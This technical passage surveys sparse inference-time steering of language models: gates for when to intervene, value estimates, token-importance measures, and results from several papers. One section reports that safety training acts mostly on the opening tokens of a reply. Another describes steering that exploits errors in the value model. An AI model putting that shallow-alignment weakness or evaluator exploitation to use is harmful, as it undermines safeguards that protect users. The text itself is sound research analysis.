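Penalizing divergence more heavily changes which positions are worth correcting. With λ = 2, the gain at the fork falls to 0.049, just below the penalty for intervening, while the gain at the rare disaster falls only to 0.080. A controller that has to stay close to the base model would therefore leave the fork alone and remove the disaster, which is the opposite of what the entropy rule does.

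### Taking later corrections into account

So far V has been a known number, but the value of an unfinished text depends on how it continues. Suppose one token remains, and the base model is equally likely to produce an ending that scores 1 or one that scores 0. Without steering, the text's expected value is 0.5. Steering with no fixed penalty would raise this to 0.72, after subtracting the penalty for divergence. With a fixed penalty of 0.05, the value would be 0.67.

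The rule is optimal only if V is the value under the sparse controller itself, including the cost of its later interventions. Write W for this value. For a finished text, W is the score. For an unfinished one, it is the larger of two numbers:

W(text) = max{ E_p[W(text + y)], λ ln E_p[exp(W(text + y)/λ)] − c }

The first is the result of leaving this step alone, and the second is the result of acting. In principle, one could calculate W by working backwards from all possible endings.

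Using the base model's value instead can make a controller act too early. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of starting with a sound approach, which always scores 1, and a 30% chance of starting with a flawed one. After a flawed start, it has one chance to notice the mistake. It notices it 40% of the time and scores 1, and otherwise it scores 0. Under the base model, the two starts are worth 1 and 0.4, so steering at the first choice would gain 0.062, which is enough to justify acting.

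But the controller could wait and correct the model after a flawed start. That option makes the flawed start worth 0.58, even after subtracting the penalty for intervening, and the gain from acting immediately falls to 0.032. The optimal controller therefore waits, and in 70% of cases it never has to act. Its expected result is 0.875, compared with 0.853 for a controller that relies on the base model's values.

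Researchers often use the base model's value because they can estimate it by letting the model finish many texts and scoring them. Einbinder and colleagues define value this way. Hu and colleagues trained their value models on responses from existing datasets. This avoids generating new responses but adds another mismatch, because the existing ones may not resemble what the steered model would write. A value that accounts for later corrections would change whenever the penalty for correcting, the correction strength or the gate changed.

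### Learning when to take over

Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, study a fixed penalty for overriding a default policy in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The default can be anything from random moves to an expert program. At each step, the learner either lets the default act or chooses the action itself and loses η from its reward. Jacq and colleagues proved that the optimal learner takes over only when the "lazy-gap" exceeds η. The lazy-gap is the value of the best action minus the average value of the default's actions, so it is the limit of G as λ approaches zero. It equals 0.3 at the fork and 0.1 at the rare disaster.

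The values in this rule are again those of the optimal policy with its penalties. But if the lazy-gap calculated from the default policy's own values never exceeds η, then never taking over is optimal. The same argument works for G, so a developer can use the base model's values to test whether a given penalty makes it optimal never to steer.

In one experiment by Jacq and colleagues, the learner had to cross three rivers on a grid. The default policy was perfect on land and moved at random on the bridges, and the optimal learner took over only on the bridges. In the video game Breakout, where the default pressed buttons at random, the learner took over just before the ball reached the paddle. On several harder games, it did nearly as well as a standard learning program while choosing only a small share of the actions. It scored almost as much on Gravitar while choosing less than 10% of the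 actions, and 80% as much on Zaxxon while choosing less than 30%.

These scores are averages of only three runs, and random button presses are a much weaker default than a language model. Still, the games show that an arcade score can depend on a few well-timed choices. The penalty can also be too high for learning. In a grid puzzle where a small reward distracted the learner from a larger one, a penalty of 0.03 helped it find the larger reward, but at 0.05 it never took over.

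LICRA, a method from Mguni and colleagues, uses two learned policies. One selects an action, and the other takes that action as input and determines whether to carry it out. As in the formula for W, the value of each state is the larger of two quantities: the value of intervening now, minus the penalty for intervening, and the value of doing nothing for one step. Mguni and colleagues proved that applying this comparison repeatedly converges to the optimal value, and that a version that learns from experience does too.

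Mguni and colleagues tested LICRA on tasks that penalized every action. In a simulated investment problem with a fee for each transfer, it reached an average score of 26.4, compared with 19.6 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In a driving simulator that penalized accelerating and braking, LICRA scored 2.63 and PPO 0.24. They suggest that doing nothing is easier for LICRA. An algorithm that picks any acceleration between −1 and 1 will rarely pick exactly zero, so it incurs the fixed penalty at nearly every step. A program learning to set the strength of a steering vector at each token would have the same difficulty. This is a practical reason to learn the gate separately from the strength.

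LICRA can also handle a strict limit on the number of actions by including the number left in the state and heavily penalising exceeding the limit. For text, the controller would then compare the gain from intervening with the value of saving an intervention for later, instead of with the fixed penalty c. Suppose a controller has one intervention left and is at the rare disaster, where the gain is 0.095. If there is a 50% chance of meeting the fork later, saving the intervention is worth 0.075, so the controller should act now. If the chance is 80%, saving it is worth 0.12, so the controller should wait. Smaller gains become worth taking towards the end of a reply because fewer opportunities remain.

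### What justifies a fixed price for text

A thruster uses no fuel when it is off, but it is less obvious why changing a token should carry a minimum penalty. The most common argument for sparse steering is that it saves computation. When Hu and colleagues combined their entropy gate with best-of-N sampling, which generates several replies and keeps the best, the combination needed three to six times fewer passes through the network for the same quality.

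Most of the computation goes into deciding whether to intervene, so the saving comes from a gate that takes little compute and avoids computing values at most positions. Suppose half the positions with high entropy are like the synonyms and half are like the fork. After subtracting the penalty for intervening, checking such a position gains 0.10 half the time, or 0.05 on average, so the check is worthwhile only if its own penalty is less than 0.05.

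Human review comes closer to a true fixed cost, because a person who has to approve every change may take as long to review a small one as a large one. The total review cost then depends on what counts as a change. In the rare-disaster example, a controller that adjusts the probabilities intervenes every time it reaches that position. A controller that lets the base model draw a token first, and replaces it only if it is disastrous, intervenes 1% of the time. This reduces the expected review cost from 0.05 to 0.0005, and the resulting text is practically the same.

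Einbinder and colleagues built a filter that works this way. The base model draws a token, and the filter accepts it if its estimated value is above a threshold. Otherwise, the model draws another. They also proved a limit on how often the filter intervenes unnecessarily, assuming the values are exact. If 90% of the base model's replies to a prompt are safe and the threshold is 0.1, the filter interferes with at most 1.2% of the safe ones. Because real estimates contain errors, in practice they set the threshold by checking it on a separate set of safe replies.

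A short list of interventions is also easier to audit. Jacq and colleagues argue that experts can compare the moments when a learner takes over with their own knowledge of the task, and check whether the improvement over the default was worth it. Experts can do this with a log of ten replaced tokens, but not with a slight shift at every token of a long reply. Jacq and colleagues distinguish this from an explanation, because the list shows where the learner took over but not why.

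Errors in the value estimate are another reason to intervene less often. Suppose the two synonyms have equal value, but the estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Without a fixed penalty for intervening, the controller would steer towards whichever synonym happened to get the higher estimate, moving away from the base model for no benefit. With a penalty of 0.05, it would do so only about 28% of the time.

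A fixed penalty for intervening gives much less protection against large errors on rare tokens. Suppose a harmless token with a 1% probability has a true value of 1, like all the others, but the value model estimates it at 4. With λ = 0.5, the apparent gain from steering is 0.78, far above the penalty, and the controller raises the token's probability to 80%. An equally large error in the other direction has no effect, because the apparent gain from removing the token is only 0.025. Steering therefore favours tokens that the value model overrates. Entesari and colleagues likewise warn that strong optimisation can favour text that exploits the evaluator without improving the response.

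The filter avoids this failure because it doesn't favour a rare token that passes over any other that does. But if the value model wrongly puts the most likely token below the threshold, the filter rejects it and leaves the model with unlikely alternatives. Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with a tilting method on three safety datasets while adding increasing amounts of noise to the estimates. The filter produced more harmless replies in 14 of 15 comparisons, but it wasn't clearly less sensitive to noise. On one dataset, its share of harmless replies fell from 93.5% without noise to 87.5% with the most noise, while the tilting method's share stayed at 79.5%.

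A few corrections can do nearly as well as constant steering only if most of the gain comes from a few tokens, so even a well-justified penalty per intervention doesn't guarantee sparse steering. Take two 500-token replies in which the gains add up to 5. In the first, every token has a gain of 0.01. With a penalty of 0.05 the controller never acts, while with a penalty of 0.005 it acts at all 500 tokens and keeps half the total gain after subtracting the penalties. In the second, ten tokens have a gain of 0.5 each and the rest have none. The controller acts ten times with either penalty, and keeps 4.5 of the 5 even with the higher one.

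## How unevenly tokens affect the outcome

Researchers often look for the tokens that matter by comparing the predictions of a weak model and a strong one. To conclude that a controller needs to act only where the predictions differ, they must show that the predictions differ at only a few tokens, that changing those tokens is enough to change the result, and that the controller can find them without running the strong model throughout. The evidence for each of these claims comes from different experiments.

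### Where a small and a large model differ

Shen and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model without reasoning training, solve problems from six mathematics benchmarks. At each token they compared its predictions with those of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with about 13 times as many parameters. They scored the difference by cross-entropy:

s = −Σ p(y) · ln r(y)

Here p is the small model's distribution over next tokens and r is the large model's. The score is high when the small model assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the large model.

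A small share of the tokens accounts for most of the total score. Shen and colleagues measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every token has the same score and close to 1 if a single token has all of it. They found an average of 0.936, the same value as if 6.4% of the tokens shared the total equally and the rest had none.

The highest-scoring 1% of tokens in each solution tended to come early. They were most common about 5% of the way through the text, and after the first 20% they were about as frequent as chance would predict. Many were planning words, such as "first", "therefore" and "wait". Among the tokens that Shen and colleagues could classify as planning or calculation, planning words made up 14.1% of the high-scoring ones and 1.9% overall. This classification is crude, since it counts "so" and "how" as planning wherever they appear.

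Part of the concentration comes from the measure, cross-entropy, which is the KL divergence of p from r plus the small model's entropy. If both models are evenly split between the same two synonyms, the score is 0.69 even though they agree perfectly. The score is close to zero when both are almost certain of the same token, as they are for most tokens in a text. Any two competent models would therefore produce uneven scores. The entropy term also helps explain why the highest-scoring tokens overlap so much with those where the small model is most uncertain.

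The scores do contain some information that entropy lacks. Shen and colleagues averaged the 100 highest scores in each solution to predict whether its answer was wrong. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a wrong solution had a higher average than a correct one in 85% of random pairs, compared with 82% for entropy. On the harder MATH500, the figures were 77% and 72%.

### Replacing single tokens

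To test whether these tokens affect the result, Shen and colleagues built a gate with two conditions. They first ran the small model on 500 practice problems and set a threshold τ that only the top 3% or 5% of scores exceeded. They also calculated λ, the average score above the threshold divided by the average of all scores. The gate opens at token t if

s(t) > τ and s(t) > λ · (average score of the previous 64 tokens)

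The second condition keeps the gate from opening repeatedly in a passage where all the scores are high. With the 3% setting calibrated on GSM8K, τ is 0.47 and λ is 3.1. A score of 0.6 opens the gate if the recent average is 0.1, but not if the average is 0.25. When the gate opens, the large model samples one token, and the small model continues from there.

Shen and colleagues generated eight solutions per problem. Accuracy is the share of solutions that are correct, and Pass@8 is the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

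| Method | Tokens replaced | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 13.0 | 36.0 |
| Gate, stricter setting | about 4% | 29.1 | 61.4 |
| Gate, looser setting | about 13% | 52.4 | 80.0 |
| Random positions | 25% | 26.4 | 55.2 |
| Opening tokens only | 25% | 25.7 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with reasoning training | – | 43.4 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B alone | – | 78.1 | 87.3 |

Replacing a random quarter of the tokens did slightly worse than replacing the 4% chosen by the gate, so the choice of positions matters. Replacing only the opening did no better, even though the largest differences come early, so a controller that stopped after the opening would miss later tokens that matter.

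On one football problem, the small model alone immediately gave 10 as the total number of goals, then 42, then 13.5, and then repeated itself indefinitely. In the guided version, the large model replaced some tokens with words such as "Hmm", "But" and "Wait" near an ambiguous clause. The small model did most of the arithmetic and reached the correct answer, 16.

### How much of the gap closes

Shen and colleagues report that replacing about 4% of tokens recovers 91% of the gap in Pass@8 to the 0.6-billion-parameter reasoning model. Replacing 13% recovers 157%, which means the guided model beats the reasoning model. The comparison is uneven because the guided model gets help from a model 13 times larger. Measured against that larger model, replacing 4% of tokens closes about half the gap in Pass@8 and a quarter of the gap in accuracy. Since the gate needs the large model throughout, anyone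 who can run this system could use the large model alone and get better answers.

At the 13% rate, 152 of 400 problems went from no correct solution to at least one, and only 3 went the other way. This measure misses partial losses, because a problem that drops from eight correct solutions to one counts as unchanged. For a second small model, Qwen3-1.7B, replacing about 6% of tokens lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 75.4 to 72.0, even though Pass@8 rose from 93 to 97. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition problems, the model's accuracy rose from 5.0 to 20.4. Sparse replacement may therefore do more harm than good on problems that a model usually solves by itself.

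A pair of Llama models gives a fairer comparison, because the base model and the reasoning model that helps it both have 8 billion parameters. With this pair, the gate had to replace far more tokens. Replacing 3% of tokens recovered only 21% of the gap in Pass@8, while replacing 12% recovered 78% and replacing 20% recovered 91%.

The evidence outside mathematics is more limited. On 50 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, replacing 5% of tokens raised accuracy from 22.5% to 37.1%, still well below the large model's 63.2%. Pass@8 reached 88%, above the large model's 78%, but random guessing would score about 90% because each question has four options.

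### Comparing a model with itself

Comparing the same model before and after training avoids differences in size. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by different recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. DAPO allows larger changes and produced the stronger model.

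They measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. Unlike KL divergence, it is the same in both directions and can't exceed 0.69 nats. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of tokens for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed many more tokens, so training doesn't always produce sparse differences.

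On average, the divergence was highest at the start of a solution and rose slightly again at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual solutions had large differences throughout.

Meng and colleagues then swapped tokens in both directions. In one test, the base model generated the solution, but the trained model sampled the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. In the reverse test, the models switched roles. The results below are for AIME 2024.

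| Recipe | Main writer | Tokens changed | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 3.9% (38 tokens) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 5.0% (29 tokens) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 7.8% (280 tokens) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 10.1% (173 tokens) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

The best evidence that changing a small share of tokens can be enough is that swapping the trained model's tokens into the base model's text recovered the whole benefit of training, without a larger model's help. Random replacement improved accuracy only slowly. The reverse swaps show that the trained model's advantage depends on its choices at a similarly small share of tokens.

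The percentages in the table leave out cases where both models would have chosen the same token. With those included, the intervention rate for the base model's solutions was 7.6% for SimpleRL and 11.9% for DAPO.

Accuracy also rose gradually as Meng and colleagues allowed more swaps. The first few helped, but most of the benefit built up over dozens or hundreds, which doesn't fit the idea that one or two early choices settle the outcome. Stronger results also took more swaps, both in number and as a share of the text.

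Where the two models differed most, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's choice therefore adds little KL divergence. Forcing a token with a base probability of 20%, for example, adds only 1.6 nats.

### When small differences add up

Few large differences don't guarantee that correcting them is enough, because small ones can add up over a long text. Meng and colleagues prove a bound on what remains. Suppose the trained model takes over wherever the KL divergence between the two models exceeds ε. Then

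KL(mixed text ‖ trained model's text) ≤ ε · (expected number of untouched tokens)

The swapped tokens add nothing to the sum because the trained model samples them, and each of the other tokens adds at most ε.

The bound is too loose to explain the experimental results. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 untouched tokens, it allows a total of 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, guarantees that the two success rates are within 10 percentage points of each other only if the total is at most 0.02 nats, an average of 0.00002 nats per untouched token. Meng and colleagues point out that the actual average is typically far below the threshold, but only the swap experiments show that the remaining differences do little harm.

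A high Gini coefficient is even weaker evidence, because it measures how unevenly the differences are spread, not how much the small ones add up to.

### Training on the uncertain tokens

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies this question in the context of training. In text from Qwen3-8B, just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth had an entropy above 0.67. The highest-entropy tokens were often words that connect steps of an argument, such as "however", "since" and "suppose".

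"Beyond the 80/20 Rule" reports training three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch to update the models. Compared with learning from all tokens, this raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 55.8% to 63.5% on AIME 2024 and from 45.6% to 56.7% on AIME 2025. The 14-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points on each, and the 8-billion-parameter model about 1. Learning only from the other 80% of tokens worked much worse.

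This shows which tokens are useful for learning, not where a controller should act. Training changes weights that the model uses at every token, so training on uncertain tokens can also affect confident ones. The 32-billion-parameter model also wrote solutions about a quarter longer on AIME 2024, and the extra reasoning may account for some of its gain. Wang and colleagues find their results on a Llama model less convincing because accuracy was low with either method.

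Meng and colleagues tried a related idea, giving more weight in training to the tokens whose predictions were changing most. This raised average accuracy from 42.5% to 45.1%, but giving more weight to the tokens whose predictions were changing least raised it almost as much, to 44.9%. How much a token's predictions change during training is evidently not a reliable guide to how much weight the token should get.

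### Safety training and the opening words

For refusals of harmful requests, the opening words matter most. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions of safety-trained models with those of their base models on harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

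Starting a reply with a short refusal phrase can make even a model without safety training refuse. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the harmful requests in one test set. When Qi and colleagues started its replies with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned from ordinary text how refusals tend to continue.

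Safety training that mainly changes the opening of a reply is very efficient in terms of the number of tokens changed, but Qi and colleagues consider it a weakness. If a reply doesn't begin with a refusal, the safety-trained model's later predictions are close to the base model's, so little brings the text back to a refusal. A controller that acts only on the opening has the same problem, because it can't correct anything that goes wrong afterwards.

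*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the pattern to how models learn. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the model already gives the rest of the refusal a probability close to 1, so training has little left to change. A small change in a token's logit changes its probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 99%.

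Training can reduce this concentration. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that begin badly and then turn into refusals, which extended the effect of safety training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a method that trains in stages. In tests on three models, the method suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training. Average suppression over positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

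### Which differences change the answer

Two models can choose different tokens without changing the result. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) separated harmless differences from important ones in 7.6 million tokens written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model would have chosen a different token 10.8% of the time. For each difference, the large model finished the sentence from the small model's token, and a third model judged whether the meaning or logic had changed. The meaning or logic changed for 4.9% of all tokens, so more than half the differences were harmless. These tokens made up 2.8% of the total in mathematics, 4.7% in programming and 9.7% in question answering, so control may need to change a larger share of tokens elsewhere than it does in mathematics.

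This test covers only the text up to the end of a sentence. Meng and colleagues found that the base-model tokens that derailed solutions were mostly plausible, and many looked interchangeable with the ones they replaced. Some differences that seem harmless at first may therefore matter later.

The most direct test is to estimate the value of the text before and after each token. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a binary search for "pivotal tokens", where the probability of a correct answer changes sharply. *Cliff Tokens* tests every token. It completes each unfinished solution 64 times and counts a token as a cliff if the success rate falls by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error. For example, a fall from 70% to 40% counts, but a fall from 70% to 50% doesn't.

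One token can make a large difference. For incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to grade-school problems, new attempts succeeded 60% of the time when they started just before the first cliff and 23% of the time when they started just after it. These attempts were separate from the ones used to find the cliffs, so sampling error in the search can't explain the gap.

Only 358 of the 1,610 solutions in the study had a cliff, and almost half of those had more than one. About a third of the solutions with a cliff still ended with the correct answer, because the model later corrected or worked around the problem. A controller that corrected every cliff would often intervene where the model could have recovered by itself.

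*Cliff Tokens* classifies 47.9% of the cliffs in Qwen3-8B's solutions as tokens that the model was more than 99% certain to choose. A gate that relies on uncertainty would miss all of them. However, most of these cliffs are probably sampling error, unless the model sampled under different settings when completing the solutions. The success probability before a token is the average of the success probabilities after each possible next token, weighted by how likely each token is. If one token has 99% of the weight, choosing it can lower the true success probability by at most one percentage point, but the smallest drop that counts as a cliff is 18 points.

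A model can still make confident mistakes, but they don't appear as sudden drops in its success probability, because that probability is already low when the model is almost certain to make the mistake. Meng and colleagues provide better evidence that confidently predicted tokens matter, since DAPO changed some of the base model's confident predictions as well as its uncertain ones.

### Finding the tokens cheaply

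Measuring success at every token is far too slow for use during generation. The search in *Cliff Tokens* took 4,047 hours on A100 processors, or about two and a half hours per solution. A practical gate needs a signal that is faster to compute and identifies roughly the same tokens.

When Shen and colleagues used the small model's own entropy instead of cross-entropy to choose which tokens to replace, replacing about 8% of tokens gave an accuracy of 65.8 and a Pass@8 of 87.2. This was better than the cross-entropy gate's result with 13% of tokens replaced, and the Pass@8 matched that of the large model alone. The tokens where the two models differ most are therefore not necessarily the best ones to replace. Because the entropy comes from the small model, the large model doesn't have to run at every token, although each time it is used it must first process the tokens the small model has generated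 since it was last used.

Entropy still flags some harmless choices, such as the one between "company" and "company's" in an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025). Fu and colleagues instead trained a 56-million-parameter network to recognise the important differences. It takes only the small model's outputs and activations as input. Entropy averaged 3.8 times as high at the important tokens as elsewhere, and rare words were also more likely to matter. When the large model wrote 12.9% of the tokens, the system was 4.6 times as accurate as the small model alone. It was about as accurate as the large model and ran 2.8 times as fast.

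The training labels took 2.3 days to produce on eight processors, but developers only need to produce them once. The network calls the large model at more than twice the 4.9% rate in the labelled data. Some of the extra calls are probably false alarms, but important choices may also be more common in the mixed text than in the large model's own writing, from which the labels came.

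## Deciding when to intervene

The simplest rule for deciding when to intervene is a fixed schedule, such as steering every tenth token regardless of the text. A rule that depends on the text is worth using only if it outperforms the fixed schedule at the same intervention rate. Control engineers have calculated how much better such a rule can do in one basic case.

### A clock against a threshold

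Suppose an error starts at zero and moves randomly up or down by 1 at each step. A controller can reset it to zero, but only once every h steps on average. The aim is to keep the average squared error small.

A clock resets the error to zero every h steps. If the error is x, its square after the next step is either (x + 1)² or (x − 1)², which average to x² + 1, so the expected squared error grows by 1 per step. It is t at t steps after a reset and averages about h/2 over a cycle.

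A threshold rule resets the error when it reaches d or −d. At that moment its square is d², and since the square grows by 1 per step on average, a cycle lasts d² steps on average. To use the same number of resets as the clock, the controller needs d² = h. Between resets the error spends most of its time near zero. In an average cycle it spends d − |x| steps at position x, so

average squared error = Σ x² · (d − |x|) / d² ≈ d²/6 = h/6

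With h = 100, resetting on a fixed schedule leaves an average squared error of 49.5, while a threshold of 10 leaves 16.5. The threshold rule's error is a third as large because some scheduled resets are wasted on errors that have already cancelled out, while some large errors persist until the next reset is due.

Bernhardsson and Åström (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, derived the continuous version of this result. An ordinary periodic controller, which holds its push constant between measurements instead of resetting the error at once, does even worse, with 4.7 times the error of the threshold rule. For this one-dimensional system, *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* proves that the threshold rule is optimal among rules that act at the same average rate and use no future information. Bernhardsson and Åström also found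 that the threshold rule's advantage grows when existing errors lead to larger ones, as they might in a text where one mistake makes the next more likely.

### When the advantage shrinks

The factor of three assumes that the controller checks the error continuously. If it checks only every 10 steps, a formula from Bernhardsson and Åström gives an average squared error of about 24 instead of 17 for a threshold of 10. That is still about half the error from intervening on a fixed schedule, so a gate that checks once per sentence could keep much of the benefit.

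Failed corrections do more damage. *Scheduling packets for event-triggered control* (Rabi and Johansson, 2009) studies controllers that send their corrections over a shared radio channel, where some messages collide and never arrive. If a share p of the corrections fails, the threshold rule's error grows by a factor of (1 + 5p)/(1 − p). With a quarter of them lost, the error triples, and the rule is no better than a fixed schedule whose corrections all arrive, though it still beats a fixed schedule that loses the same share. In text generation, the equivalent of a lost message is an intervention that the model works around in the text it generates next.

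The number of dimensions matters most for activation steering. In *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (2017), Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues proved that in n dimensions the clock's error is between 1 + 2/n and 3 times that of the best event-based rule. The ratio is lowest when every direction is equally noisy and equally important. With 1,000 such dimensions, the event-based rule's advantage is 0.2%, because the random movements average out and the total squared error grows at a nearly constant rate. The ratio approaches 3 when a single direction dominates. A gate that measures how far a whole activation has strayed may therefore do little better than a clock, while one that reads a single relevant direction, such as toxicity, can keep the advantage.

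Intervening on a fixed schedule can also work better than intervening in response to events. *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system* (2023) proves this for a network of systems meant to agree with each other, provided the network is large enough.

### Steering where the model is uncertain

Nobody can directly measure the error of an unfinished text, so practical gates use substitutes. Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), proposed by Hu and colleagues, uses the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution. If the entropy is below a threshold, the base model samples a token as usual. Otherwise, a value model scores the ten most likely tokens, and the base model samples from the reweighted probabilities, with β = 1.

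The value model is a language model with an extra output that produces a score. Hu and colleagues trained it on about 117,000 prompts and responses rated by a separate reward model. A reward model rates complete responses, but SIA needs scores for unfinished ones. The usual solution is to train the prediction at every token to match the final rating, but this makes the predictions nearly identical after the first few tokens. Hu and colleagues instead require only that the average prediction match the rating.

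This leaves the value model free to distinguish good tokens from bad ones, and it did so in tests. Inserting the phrase "Banana elephant purple." halfway through a response lowered the scores at those words to 4.8 standard deviations below the rest, compared with 1.3 for a value model trained in the usual way. The new value model raised the average reward from −6.5 to 16.3 when used at every token to steer Qwen3-1.7B on harmful requests, while the usual kind raised it to 13.0.

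However, the training does not require the predictions to be expected final scores. For a two-token response with a rating of 1, predictions of 0 and 2 fit as perfectly as predictions of 1 and 1. The test with the nonsense phrase also suggests that the predictions are closer to ratings of the latest words. The score dips at the phrase and then recovers, but an expected final score should stay lower because the nonsense is still in the response. Ratings of the latest words can help to choose the next token, but they may miss a plausible word that leads to trouble later.

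### Entropy against position and attention

Hu and colleagues compared several gates on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. They used 100 harmful requests from HEx-PHI and 100 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, and varied each gate's threshold to cover a range of intervention rates.

| Gate | When it opens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | With a fixed probability | Poor in all settings |
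| Position | During the first tokens of a response | Competitive on harmful requests at low rates, weaker on everyday instructions |
| Entropy | When the next token is uncertain | Best overall |
| Attention | When the model has been drawing on distant parts of the text | Inconsistent |

The attention gate has to use the previous token's attention pattern because the next token's doesn't exist yet. Hu and colleagues also tried gates that open when entropy or attention distance jumps from one token to the next, but these did worse than a gate based on entropy itself.

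Qi and colleagues found that refusals depend heavily on the response's opening words, which fits the position gate's success on harmful requests. The entropy gate also acted mostly near the start on those requests, but it spread its interventions more evenly on everyday instructions, which a position gate can't do.

An entropy threshold close to 1.0 gave the best intervention rates, mostly between 20% and 80%, for both kinds of task, so a developer can use one threshold for several purposes. The amount of steering will still vary between tasks, because harmful requests made the models more uncertain and so triggered steering more often.

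A threshold of 1.0 is fairly strict. If it is in nats, a choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, too low to trigger steering, while an even choice between three has 1.10, which is enough. The gate would also skip the 70/30 choice from the earlier example, even though steering there was worth the fixed penalty.

Steering about 20% of tokens gave roughly the same quality as best-of-N sampling with eight responses. Hu and colleagues estimated that steering required about 2 extra passes per token, compared with 8 for the eight responses. SIA needed to steer 20% to 40% of tokens to match a search that repeatedly compares eight 16-token continuations. On a single processor, combining SIA with best-of-N was 5.5 to 18.9 times as fast as best-of-N alone at matched quality, but used about twice as much memory.

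The comparison with best-of-N isn't quite even, because SIA sampled from the ten most likely tokens at each step, while best-of-N sampled from the 40 most likely. Sampling from more tokens gives best-of-N more varied responses to choose from, but probably also makes the average response worse.

### Why steering every token can do worse

Most of these scores come from a reward model. Hu and colleagues trained the value model using another reward model from the same series, built on a different language model. The two reward models may share flaws that SIA could exploit, so Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate 100 responses from each benchmark on a scale from 1 to 10.

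| Model | Harmful requests, dense | Harmful requests, SIA | Everyday instructions, dense | Everyday instructions, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.11 | 8.17 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.56 | 9.34 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.49 | 5.33 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

GPT-4o scored dense steering slightly higher than SIA on harmful requests for two of the three models, and scored SIA higher on everyday instructions for all three. Most of the gaps are too small to mean much with 100 responses. The largest is for Qwen3-4B on everyday instructions, where dense steering added almost nothing to the unsteered model's score of 7.17 and sparse steering added half a point. The results support the claim that sparse steering can match dense steering, but they are weaker evidence that it does better.

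When dense steering does worse than sparse steering, the cause may be errors in the value model. With exact values and no penalty per intervention, the optimal controller steers at every position where the possible next tokens differ in value. If a sparse controller scores higher while staying closer to the base model, the dense controller can't have been optimal, so its values must have been wrong.

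Errors in the value model do the most harm when the language model is confident about the next token. Steering favours unlikely tokens that the value model overrates. Average reward scores in these experiments range from about −23 for the worst model to 18 for the best, and on that scale an error of 5 points is enough to raise a token's probability from 1% to 60%. The entropy gate prevents this by not steering when the model is almost certain of the next token. Hu and colleagues mention noise in the value model as a reason for the losses, and they found that sparse steering tolerates a larger β. Under dense steering, a larger β made the Qwen models worse on everyday instructions.

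If noise is the explanation, a better value model should move the best intervention rate towards 100%. Hu and colleagues compared their two ways of training value models under dense steering, so the comparison doesn't settle whether this happens. They also found that the best rate was often lower when a value model guided a language model larger than itself. This could be because smaller value models make more mistakes, but it could also be because larger language models need less correction.

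Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some tokens predicted with high confidence have large effects later. A better value model wouldn't help an entropy gate catch them.

### Letting another model choose the word

*Nudging* switches to the small chat model whenever the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold. Fei and colleagues tested this signal by comparing base models with the chat versions trained from them. They counted a position as important if the chat model's most likely token wasn't among the base model's top three. In Llama-2-70B's answers to maths problems, a threshold of 50% caught over 80% of the important positions while selecting only 11% of all positions. Where the base model's most likely token had a probability below 10%, the chat model's most likely token was different more than 90% of the time.

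The method also depends on the small chat model's predictions being similar to those of a large one. At important positions, the large chat model's most likely word was among the small one's top three 58% to 88% of the time for the Llama-2 and Gemma-2 families, but only 38% to 47% for OLMo.

Fei and colleagues then tested 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. The table shows average accuracy.

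| Family | Large base model | Small chat model | *Nudging* | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

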